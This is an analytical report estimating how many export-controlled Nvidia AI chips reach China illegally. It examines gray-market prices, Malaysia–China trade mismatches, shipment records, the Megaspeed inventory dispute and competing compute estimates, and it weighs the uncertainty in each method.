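Older chips became more expensive too. The price of an A100 server roughly tripled from late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Higher prices give owners a reason to sell hardware they already have, so dealers could report more sales even as new shipments fell.

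The number of offers can be just as misleading. After the remote-access rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule. Some of those chips might later be smuggled into China, but they were for sale because their intended customers had gone, not because smugglers had brought in new stock.

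Price changes also affect any estimate of chip numbers based on the value of gray-market sales. At the price of late 2025, $1 billion would have bought about 1,750 B300 servers, or 14,000 chips. At $3 million a server, it would buy only 333 servers, or about 2,700 chips. The value of the trade could therefore have doubled over the year while the number of chips fell by more than half.

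## What do trade statistics show?

Customs offices in both the exporting and the importing country record the quantity and value of traded goods. Comparing these two records is called mirror statistics. If exporters in Malaysia declare $100 million of servers for China, Chinese customs should record about $100 million of servers arriving from Malaysia. If China records much more, some of the goods probably left Malaysia under another description, for another declared destination, or without any declaration.

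In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found a large gap of this kind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is more than five times the amount Malaysia recorded. Juniewicz describes it as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is a weaker claim than saying smuggling caused the gap, and how strongly the gap supports that explanation depends on what else could have caused it.

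### What counts as a server?

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every trading country. Complete servers generally fall under heading 8471, which covers computers, and often under 8471.50, for processing units. Circuit boards carrying GPUs usually go under 8473.30, for computer parts, and bare chips under 8542. None of these codes distinguishes a server with eight H200s from an email server.

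Statistics on the chip trade also leave out chips built into other products. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington estimates that around 10% of the world's chip production enters the United States inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other goods, none of which count as chip imports. An analyst who looked only at trade in chips would miss nearly all AI hardware that travels in servers.

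Journalists often ignore these distinctions. Tom's Hardware reported from Taiwanese government data that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of "computer systems" to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. For April, Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gave a figure of $2.74 billion from the same government agency but called the goods GPUs. If both figures come from one series, as seems likely, they cover whole computers, including memory, ordinary processors and any machines without GPUs.

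AI servers are still the obvious explanation for such a sudden rise. Shipments in the two months totaled $4.6 billion, more than China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years, so Malaysia had received more than enough hardware to account for the gap.

### How smuggling could produce the gap

Someone moving controlled servers through Malaysia has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Malaysia has required a permit to ship AI chips of American origin since 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Even before that, an honest export declaration would have contradicted any claim the buyer had made to the supplier that the servers would stay in Malaysia.

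There is less reason to lie in China, where dealers can sell the servers openly. An importer who declares them correctly gets papers to show to a buyer and can usually reclaim the value-added tax. (This was less true for the H20 once China began to restrict it in 2025.)

Malaysian customs has caught shippers misdeclaring servers in a way that would produce such a gap. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million), that the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). The October shipment in the Fortune article was 30 servers declared as electric components. If servers like these reached China and the importer declared them correctly, they would add to China's server imports but not to Malaysia's server exports. But both seizures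 came after the period Juniewicz studied, and officials said only that the goods were going elsewhere in Asia.

The effect on the gap depends on what people declare at each end. Here is what would happen with an invented batch of servers worth $100 million:

| Declared in Malaysia as | Declared in China as | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for China | Servers from Malaysia | None |
| Components for China | Servers from Malaysia | +$100 million |
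| Servers for Hong Kong | Servers from Malaysia | +$100 million |
| Components for China | Components from Malaysia | None |
| Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Servers for China | Components from Malaysia | −$100 million |

If smugglers declare servers as components in both countries, the shipment adds nothing to either country's server total. Goods that nobody declares, such as chips in a suitcase, don't appear in any total. Smuggling of either kind could be very large without changing the gap between the two countries' totals, and a batch declared as servers only in Malaysia would offset part of the gap created by other shipments.

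Smuggled servers can also leave no gap in the trade statistics if everyone declares them truthfully to customs. Before Malaysia introduced its permit requirement, an exporter could break American law by sending H100s to China without necessarily breaking Malaysian law. Some of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia did record may therefore also be leakage.

### Could the gap have an innocent cause?

Two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, even without smuggling. Export values usually leave out international freight and insurance, while import values include them. But servers are expensive for their weight, so these charges add little to their value, and even an extra 10% would only raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion.

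Timing also matters little. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, so the export and the import are recorded in different years. Monthly trade can also be erratic. Global AI-related imports, for example, fell by 17% between January and February 2022 in a Federal Reserve (2026) series. Most of this evens out over two years. China's recorded server imports from Malaysia averaged about $160 million a month, so even a whole month's trade falling outside the two-year period would explain only 5% of the gap.

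A middleman may also have raised the price between the two declarations, perhaps to twice what the manufacturer charged. Doubling Malaysia's figure, adding 10% for freight and then adding a month's imports gives about $1.5 billion, which would still leave $2.3 billion unexplained.

Trade through Hong Kong is a much harder explanation to dismiss. Chinese customs statistics normally attribute imports to the country where the goods were made, whereas exporters report the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. China's recorded imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China, even though both declarations are true and the servers may be ordinary ones that need no licence.

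An analyst could check the gap by combining the $0.6 billion with Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong. Hong Kong also publishes re-export figures by country of origin, which would show how many Malaysian-made servers went on to the mainland. If those servers filled most of the gap, it could be explained without assuming that anyone had lied to customs. Any controlled chips in them would still be leakage, but the trade totals wouldn't show how many there were.

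Some of the servers may have held H20s that China imported legally before April 2025. Less than a fifth of that $18 billion trade, shipped from Malaysian factories through Hong Kong, would have been enough to produce the whole gap. Monthly figures would help test this explanation, because a gap caused by legal H20s should have shrunk sharply after April 2025.

The way China records origin can also make the gap too small. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, if the importer declares its origin honestly. The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced equipment reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer and said it did not know how the machines had got to China. This supports the idea that servers are diverted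 through Malaysia. But if Gigabyte built those machines in Taiwan, a correct Chinese declaration would have kept them out of China's figure for imports from Malaysia.

The same trade codes also cover ordinary servers. The average value per machine would help distinguish these from AI servers, since a server with eight advanced GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary one usually costs far less. An average near $250,000 would be strong evidence of AI hardware, but a low average would not rule it out, because a few hundred AI servers could be mixed in with many cheaper machines.

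Growth in China's imports from Malaysia would be weaker evidence of smuggling than the mismatch between the two countries' records, because new factories can also increase imports. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, while American toolmakers were shifting production to Southeast Asia. Direct exports from new factories to China should appear in both countries' records, so they should not create a mismatch.

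The gap is therefore too big to be an accounting quirk, and smuggling could plausibly explain much of it. But the $3 billion is better read as the amount smuggling could explain than as a measurement of smuggled goods, because the Hong Kong figures and the average value per machine are missing.

### Shipments that name the chip

Some trade databases hold records of individual shipments with written descriptions of the goods, which are much better evidence of what was shipped. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the 50 shipments would contain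 about 430 chips.

An earlier, similar search by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Malaysia Airlines flew some of the goods to China. The records listed a company that seems to have been the freight forwarder but contained no information about the Malaysian supplier, so a shipper can name a banned chip on the paperwork and still hide who sold it.

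Juniewicz's gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would not have counted the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport, whose papers said "computer components". The national totals include servers even when their papers don't name the chips inside, but they also include servers with no controlled chips.

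The coverage differs too. C4ADS looked at three years and several countries, which should have made its figure larger. It also counted shipments to Hong Kong that may have stayed there. But researchers can get shipment records for only some countries and companies.

Scaling the $13.4 million up to a national total would require knowing what share of smugglers name the chip in their customs papers. That share is probably small, since anyone trying to avoid attention would leave the name out.

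Shipment records are more useful than national totals for following particular companies, because national totals cannot connect a purchase with a resale. In earlier work for a New York Times investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records indicated that the company had also shipped out similar hardware.

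### How many chips would $3 billion buy?

The answer depends on the price of a server, and known prices vary a lot. The table assumes that all $3 billion was spent on servers with eight controlled chips each.

| Assumed price of a server | Where the price comes from | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | Malaysian seizure, June 2026 | 16,700 | 133,000 |
| $250,000 | Super Micro case | 12,000 | 96,000 |
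| $407,000 | Malaysian seizure, October 2026 | 7,400 | 59,000 |
| $570,000 | B300 server in China, late 2025 | 5,300 | 42,000 |

The Super Micro price is probably the best single guess, because those purchases took place in the same two years. However, Chinese import values may include a markup, in which case the number of chips is lower. The number would be higher if importers understated the value to save tax.

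The range is narrower in computing power, because more expensive servers tend to hold faster chips. With the Super Micro mix of models, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e. If all the servers held B300s bought at the Chinese price, it would buy about 105,000, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e. These totals are about a sixth to a quarter of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled by the end of 2025. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, most of Epoch AI's total would have to come from other routes, from earlier years or from shipments that left no gap.

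Other routes exist. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. According to The Wire China, they went from North Carolina to New York and then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. A comparison of server trade with Malaysia would miss them, both because they took a different route and because baseboards are normally classed as parts. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the chips in the Florida case went through Malaysia, but also through Thailand. They had started in Alabama, so an accurate Chinese import declaration would not have given Malaysia as their origin.

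Not every server that leaves Malaysia for Hong Kong is meant for China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026) describes Runli Tech, a reseller in Foshan, China, that advertised 80 B300 servers held in Malaysia and planned to ship them to Hong Kong, then to Russia or any other country the buyer wanted. Malaysian exports to Hong Kong would therefore be a poor measure of leakage unless matched with arrivals on the mainland. Runli Tech has also advertised hardware in Guangzhou and Shenzhen for delivery to Russia. Any controlled chips that had entered the mainland without a licence would count as leakage, but they would stop adding to China's computing power once they were shipped to Russia.

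Adding the $3 billion gap to the case amounts could count some servers twice. Some of the alleged Earthmade shipments went through Malaysia, as did the servers in the Singapore fraud case. Those two cases involve about $690 million, equal to 23% of the gap. The similarity to Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25% is probably a coincidence. Some of the Earthmade shipments date from 2023, nobody has established where the Singapore servers ended up, and the gap would not include any servers that importers declared as Taiwanese or American.

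## Can the missing chips be found by subtraction?

Trade statistics compare two records of the same goods. A stock count compares a record with the goods themselves:

> Chips missing = chips delivered − chips located

Subtraction needs no detection rate and no help from smugglers, but any error in the number of chips delivered or the number found carries over in full to the result. Suppose a company received 1,000 chips and an inspector finds 500. A 5% error in the delivery figure changes the shortfall by only a tenth. If the inspector finds 950, the same error could double the shortfall or reduce it to zero. Subtraction therefore works best when a large share of the chips is missing. That was true of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that prosecutors have now linked to the Super Micro scheme, but it is probably not true of China as a whole.

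### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. In late 2025 Nvidia inspected the company's sites at the US government's request and listed servers and racks holding about 86,000 chips, about 50,000 fewer than the customs records show.

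The import count and the inspection count may not cover the same dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites a later Bloomberg report that at least 17,544 of the chips arrived in Malaysia in November 2025. Nvidia was already describing the results of its visits by the middle of that month. If the inspectors visited before the delivery, about a third of the shortfall is chips they could not have found.

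It is also unclear whether Nvidia was looking for all 136,000 chips. Grunewald writes that the company failed to find 50,000 of them, but Stanciuc writes that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that the count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's own list was also 50,000 chips short, its inspectors could have found every chip on it without looking for the rest.

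The mix of models suggests that nearly all the missing chips were Blackwells. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that Blackwells made up more than half of the 136,000 imported chips, or more than 68,000. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, so more than 80,000 of the chips they found must have been older models. That is more older chips than Megaspeed had supposedly imported, since fewer than 68,000 of its imports were older models.

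The figures fit much better if "more than half" refers to value. The November chips cost about $45,000 each, and at that price half of $4.6 billion would buy about 51,000 Blackwells. That leaves 85,000 older chips, close to the number Nvidia found. If all 50,000 missing chips were Blackwells at 2.5 H100e each, they would total 125,000 H100e, somewhat more than the 111,000 on Epoch AI's list.

### The dispute over the count

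Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. An Nvidia official said inspectors had also visited separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the amount in storage matched the shortfall.

Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited the sites of eight data-centre operators. Stanciuc reports that two of the eight denied holding any of Megaspeed's servers, and Nvidia would not discuss the contradiction. If the 86,000 included chips at those two sites, the shortfall was larger than 50,000.

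Jensen Huang nevertheless said in November 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one". Testimony to Congress the next month made that harder to believe. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators on 2 December that he had ordered the block on sales to Megaspeed after a site check in Malaysia. Someone at the site had told Nvidia's staff they could not open the crates, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), a reading of the 183-page transcript. Huang gave senators a similar reason the next day, saying Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look at some boxes.

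Teter was certain that he ordered the block in October 2025, but Nvidia's spokesmen and the US government date it to June. If Teter is right, Nvidia's staff saw the closed crates only weeks before the company first said that everything was in its place. They may have opened the crates on a later visit. If they didn't, "counted every one" can only mean that they counted boxes and trusted the labels. *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted Huang with the claim at the hearing.

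Huang narrowed his defence of Megaspeed during the week, as Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. He told the House on 1 December that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". For the Senate he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. A later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict a statement about what he had believed.

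Huang also told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). But he maintained that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion among the chips sent to Malaysia (Malaysiakini, *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*, 2026). Finding no evidence is much weaker than completing a count, because inspectors who couldn't open a crate would also find no evidence that chips were missing from it.

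The number of chips delivered should be the easier of the two figures to find, since Nvidia and its partners sold them. But Huang could not recall or did not know how many Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Republicans' summary of his interview in Gioino (2026), *'Troubling and potentially telling'*.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census is the right way to settle the matter, but Megaspeed chose the firm running this one.

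### What a credible count requires

A credible count would start from a list of serial numbers, compiled from the sales records of Nvidia and every server maker that supplied Megaspeed. Customs totals can help check whether the list is complete, but they don't identify individual machines. The list and the inspection also need the same closing date, with separate entries for chips in transit, returned or replaced.

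Inspectors would then need to see the hardware at every site at about the same time, because an operator with a week's notice could show them the same servers in two places. They would have to open the crates, switch on at least a random sample of the machines, and read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, because labels can be moved. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly moved real labels onto dummy servers before an inspection.

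The results should include a count for each site and each chip model, including the chips that nobody found. Outsiders can't check a claim of "substantially all" or "every one". An independent inspector would be more convincing than Nvidia, which has an interest in the answer because a large shortfall would mean that it had supplied a smuggler.

### Missing does not mean in China

Some of the 50,000 chips may have been in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin. (The Trump administration scrapped it.) A company that buys that quickly can easily end up with more servers than it has room for. An October 2025 letter published by Senator Cotton's office mentions officials finding export-controlled chips still in boxes.

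Storage is a less convincing explanation for the whole shortfall. Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion, and a cloud company earns nothing from chips in storage. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, so someone else was presumably financing the purchases and waiting for a return.

The chips could also have been in data centres that Nvidia didn't visit, or Megaspeed could have sold them to another company in the region. Some may have gone no further than Hong Kong. The import figure may also count a few chips twice, because it combines records from Malaysia and Indonesia, and a server that Megaspeed moved from one country to the other might appear in both.

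Subtraction could also give too low a figure, because a count describes one moment. A server that inspectors found in Malaysia in October could have left for China in December. The 50,000 is therefore not a firm upper limit on what Megaspeed could have diverted, though Epoch AI's model uses it as one.

Finding a chip in China is much stronger evidence. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* that Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia GB300s (a Blackwell model) to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The rack was in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte has traced equipment found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, and the chips Megaspeed brought into Malaysia in November 2025 were also GB300s. But only the serial numbers could show whether the rack in China was one of Megaspeed's.

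A standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips. Those 72 are better evidence of leakage than any 72 of the missing 50,000 chips, but they can't show where the others went.

### Checking the electricity

Servers use a lot of power, so investigators can sometimes test a claim about where they are without entering a building. Grunewald applies this test to the $2.5 billion worth of servers that reportedly went to OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok. He says they would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

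The estimate that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts is easy to reproduce. The reported $2.5 billion would buy about 10,000 servers with eight chips each. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s draws up to about 14. If half the servers had H100s and half had B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the Super Micro purchases, they would draw about 120 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling.

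OBON would therefore have needed a large part of the country's capacity, much of which other customers were presumably already using. If it had rented 20 megawatts, it could have run about 1,600 of the 10,000 servers. The check doesn't depend much on the exact price or model, because even half of the estimated demand would be hard to hide in a market that small.

It is good evidence that most of the servers were not running in Thailand, but it can't rule out a Thai warehouse, since a server in storage uses no electricity. For the same reason, the check would be of little use for Megaspeed's crates. The claim that OBON's servers went to China rests on other evidence, mainly the allegation that they were part of the Super Micro scheme and the indictment's statement that most of the servers in that scheme went to China.

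### Two counts of China's computing power

An analyst could try the same subtraction on China as a whole. If the country has more computing power than its legal imports and its own factories could have supplied, the rest might come from smuggled chips. This requires a figure for China's total computing power, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published two such figures in 2026.

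Aqib Zakaria's supply-side count, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up every source of chips:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
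| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

(The companion article gives the total as about 2.7 million.)

Legal imports are the most certain part, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish their revenue. Almost half of the 460,000 comes from the H20, and another quarter from the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed total. All these figures are still estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, which takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts and uses revenue to estimate volumes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

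Remote access is the largest part and the hardest to estimate. Zakaria gave ranges for known data centres, such as one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, then added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. Zakaria also asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino instead estimates how many chips China's AI companies need. The calculation has four steps.

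1. Answering users' requests and other everyday work, such as recommending videos, keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Chips installed for this work are busy only 55% of the time, so the work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training new models takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours each, which adds about 128,000 H100e. The sum is about 558,000.
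4. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

Corvino had some published figures to work from. The training estimate starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised that number by half, assuming that Chinese laboratories understate their use. Much of the rest is guesswork. The figure for business customers, the largest category in step 1 at 50,000 H100e, assumes that Chinese companies use about 40% as much AI as American ones. Corvino is least confident in the figure for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which adds another 45,000.

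### Why the remainder is not leakage

Leakage can't be found by subtraction from the supply-side total, because that total already includes an assumed amount of smuggling. Subtracting the other three parts only returns Zakaria's assumption of 452,000 H100e. News of the Super Micro charges had raised that assumption by 72,000, which also raised the estimate of China's total computing power.

The demand-side total doesn't contain a smuggling estimate, so subtracting from it is at least not circular:

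> 2.8 million − 460,000 legal − 904,000 Chinese − 1,026,000 remote = 410,000 H100e

That looks like an independent confirmation of the 452,000. But small changes in the inputs make it disappear:

| Change to the calculation | Remainder (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 410,000 |
| 30% of all chips in use, instead of 20% | −490,000 |
| 10% of all chips in use | 3.2 million |
| Remote access at the low end of its range | 840,000 |
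| Remote access at the high end | −360,000 |

Two of these results are impossible because they give a negative number of smuggled chips, even though every input is within the range its author considers plausible.

Subtraction is unreliable mainly because the total is so large. A 20% error in 2.7 million H100e is 540,000 H100e, more than Zakaria's estimate of all smuggling. To estimate leakage to within 100,000 H100e, an analyst would need to know the total to within about 4%, even if every other figure were exact.

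Rented chips make this worse because they are part of both the supply and demand estimates. The demand estimate is based on all the computing that Chinese companies do, including on chips in Malaysia or the United States. An analyst looking for leakage has to subtract the rented chips, and their number is the least certain figure in the supply count.

A total for chips inside China would avoid the rental problem. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so this would be about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting legal imports and Chinese chips leaves about 240,000. But the H100e conversion uses 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs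 about two petaflops. If the official figure also counts 8-bit operations, China has only about 800,000 H100e and the subtraction again gives a negative number. Chinese official figures usually refer to 16-bit numbers, which favours the higher total, but nobody knows how fully the owners of smuggled chips report them to the government.

Subtraction would be easier if analysts counted one chip model at a time. The United States presumes denial for exports of Blackwell chips such as the B200 to mainland China, so a count of B200s there would measure leakage with almost nothing to subtract. For H200s, analysts would first have to subtract those imported under licence, which Grunewald estimates at about 40,000 since the policy changed in December 2025.

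### How much is the agreement worth?

The two ChinaTalk counts differ by at most 100,000 H100e, and their authors say they did not compare numbers until both had finished. That rules out adjusting one to fit the other, but both could still be inaccurate.

The demand-side estimate ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e, depending only on the share of chips in use. Lowering that share from 20% to 17% adds almost 500,000. Even if China had 2.8 million, a method this imprecise would usually miss by several hundred thousand, so the close match is mostly luck. Corvino calls parts of the work "vibes-based guessing" and accepts that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

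The last step also seems to be wrong, because it allows for idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are busy at a given moment, but applies it to 558,000 H100e that already include idle chips. The number busy at an average moment is 237,000 for everyday work plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure and well below the supply-side range.

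The published arithmetic works if the 20% is instead the share of chips that companies have put into service. But that would mean four-fifths of China's computing power was in transit, in reserve or not yet running while dealers were charging high prices for smuggled servers. This is hard to believe, especially since more than a third of the supply-side total is rented, and companies have little reason to rent chips they don't use.

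The comparison still has some value as a check on scale. It makes a total of 200,000 or 30 million H100e look unlikely, and Zakaria is confident in the supply-side number only to within an order of magnitude. But it can't test how the total divides between categories such as smuggling and remote access. Reclassifying 300,000 H100e from remote access to smuggling would raise the estimate of leakage by two-thirds without changing the total.

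## What totals have been published, and how far do they agree?

Only a few researchers have estimated how many controlled chips reach China illegally in total. The earliest estimate, from CNAS (2023), was that smugglers were bringing in hundreds to low thousands of chips a year. Later estimates run to hundreds of thousands. The newest comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) reports, based on the firm's data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

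| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval | Roughly in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands of chips | – | A few thousand at most |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |
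| Grunewald's forecast | 2026 only | 20,000 B300-equivalents | – | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | – | 1.2 to 2.1 million |

The $3 billion trade gap that Juniewicz found covers only one route, so it doesn't belong in the table.

Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because ChinaTalk discusses the Super Micro charges, which prosecutors announced in March 2026.

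If both CNAS figures are right, smuggling grew to dozens of times its earlier level in a single year. Some of that growth was probably real, since Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 until late 2023 and so needed smugglers less. But the major newspaper investigations date from 2024, so researchers also had much more evidence for the second estimate.

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 is only about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for 2025. He made it earlier in 2026, when he expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of the computing power China would acquire that year, which would have taken roughly 480,000 H200s. By November, he estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. The forecast is probably too low, because buyers who had counted on legal H200s still needed chips, although tighter enforcement has also made smuggling harder.

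### The same years in the same unit

Epoch AI converted the other estimates so that it could compare them with its own, year by year.

| Year | Other estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI's chips | Epoch AI's H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30% higher than ChinaTalk's for 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), its figures are 54% higher in both years. Most of the extra difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. In the CNAS model, the share is about 67%, and the rest are older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

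The higher Blackwell share has some support. The Financial Times investigation by Wu and Olcott (2025), *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, drew on company filings, interviews and dozens of sales contracts. It found that the B200 had become the chip most in demand, but it covered only three months.

ChinaTalk's total adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 to CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each of those chips as one H100e. Some of them were A100s, and converting these properly reduces the 2024 part to 103,000 H100e.

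The ends of the 90% interval are also simple sums, 17,500 plus 176,000 at the low end and 780,000 plus 565,000 at the high end. Adding the ends assumes that if the estimate for one year is far too high, the other is too. If the errors in the two years are independent, the interval should be narrower, and the median should be higher than the sum of the two medians because both distributions have a long upper tail. A lognormal approximation that corrects both problems gives a median of about 450,000 H100e, almost the same as the simple sum, with an interval of roughly 250,000 to 1.1 million.

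### How independent are the estimates?

Researchers at three organisations have produced similar numbers, but this is weak confirmation because their intervals are so wide. Epoch AI points out that its median lies well within the other estimates' intervals, and theirs within its own. However, any total between 290,000 and 1.3 million H100e, a more than fourfold range, fits both Epoch AI's interval and ChinaTalk's.

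The estimates also rest on much of the same evidence:

| Evidence | CNAS, for 2024 | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reports of 2024 on sellers and brokers | Yes | Through the CNAS figure | Yes |
| CNAS's ranges for sellers and their sales | Yes | Through the CNAS figure | Yes, in the resale model |
| Financial Times report of July 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Super Micro charges of March 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

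The CNAS estimate, ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 and the result of Epoch AI's resale model all depend on what brokers told reporters in 2024. If those brokers exaggerated and the average seller really sold half as many chips, all three estimates would fall sharply but still agree with one another.

Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for comments on its report. They probably caught some mistakes, but their comments don't make the estimates more independent.

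Epoch AI's diversion model, which scales up the known cases, relies least on CNAS. Its median of 530,000 H100e is closer to ChinaTalk's total than the combined figure is. But the Super Micro case accounts for much of the known volume in that model and also raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025. If most of the servers in that case never reached China, both numbers are too high.

### How Epoch AI combines its two models

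The estimate of 660,000 combines the diversion model with the resale model, which starts from sellers inside China. Each round of the simulation draws one total from each model and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion model. The averages from all the rounds form the combined distribution.

Say the weights are 60% and 40%. If the diversion model gives 300,000 in some round and the resale model gives 1.2 million, the round counts as 660,000:

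> 0.6 × 300,000 + 0.4 × 1,200,000 = 660,000

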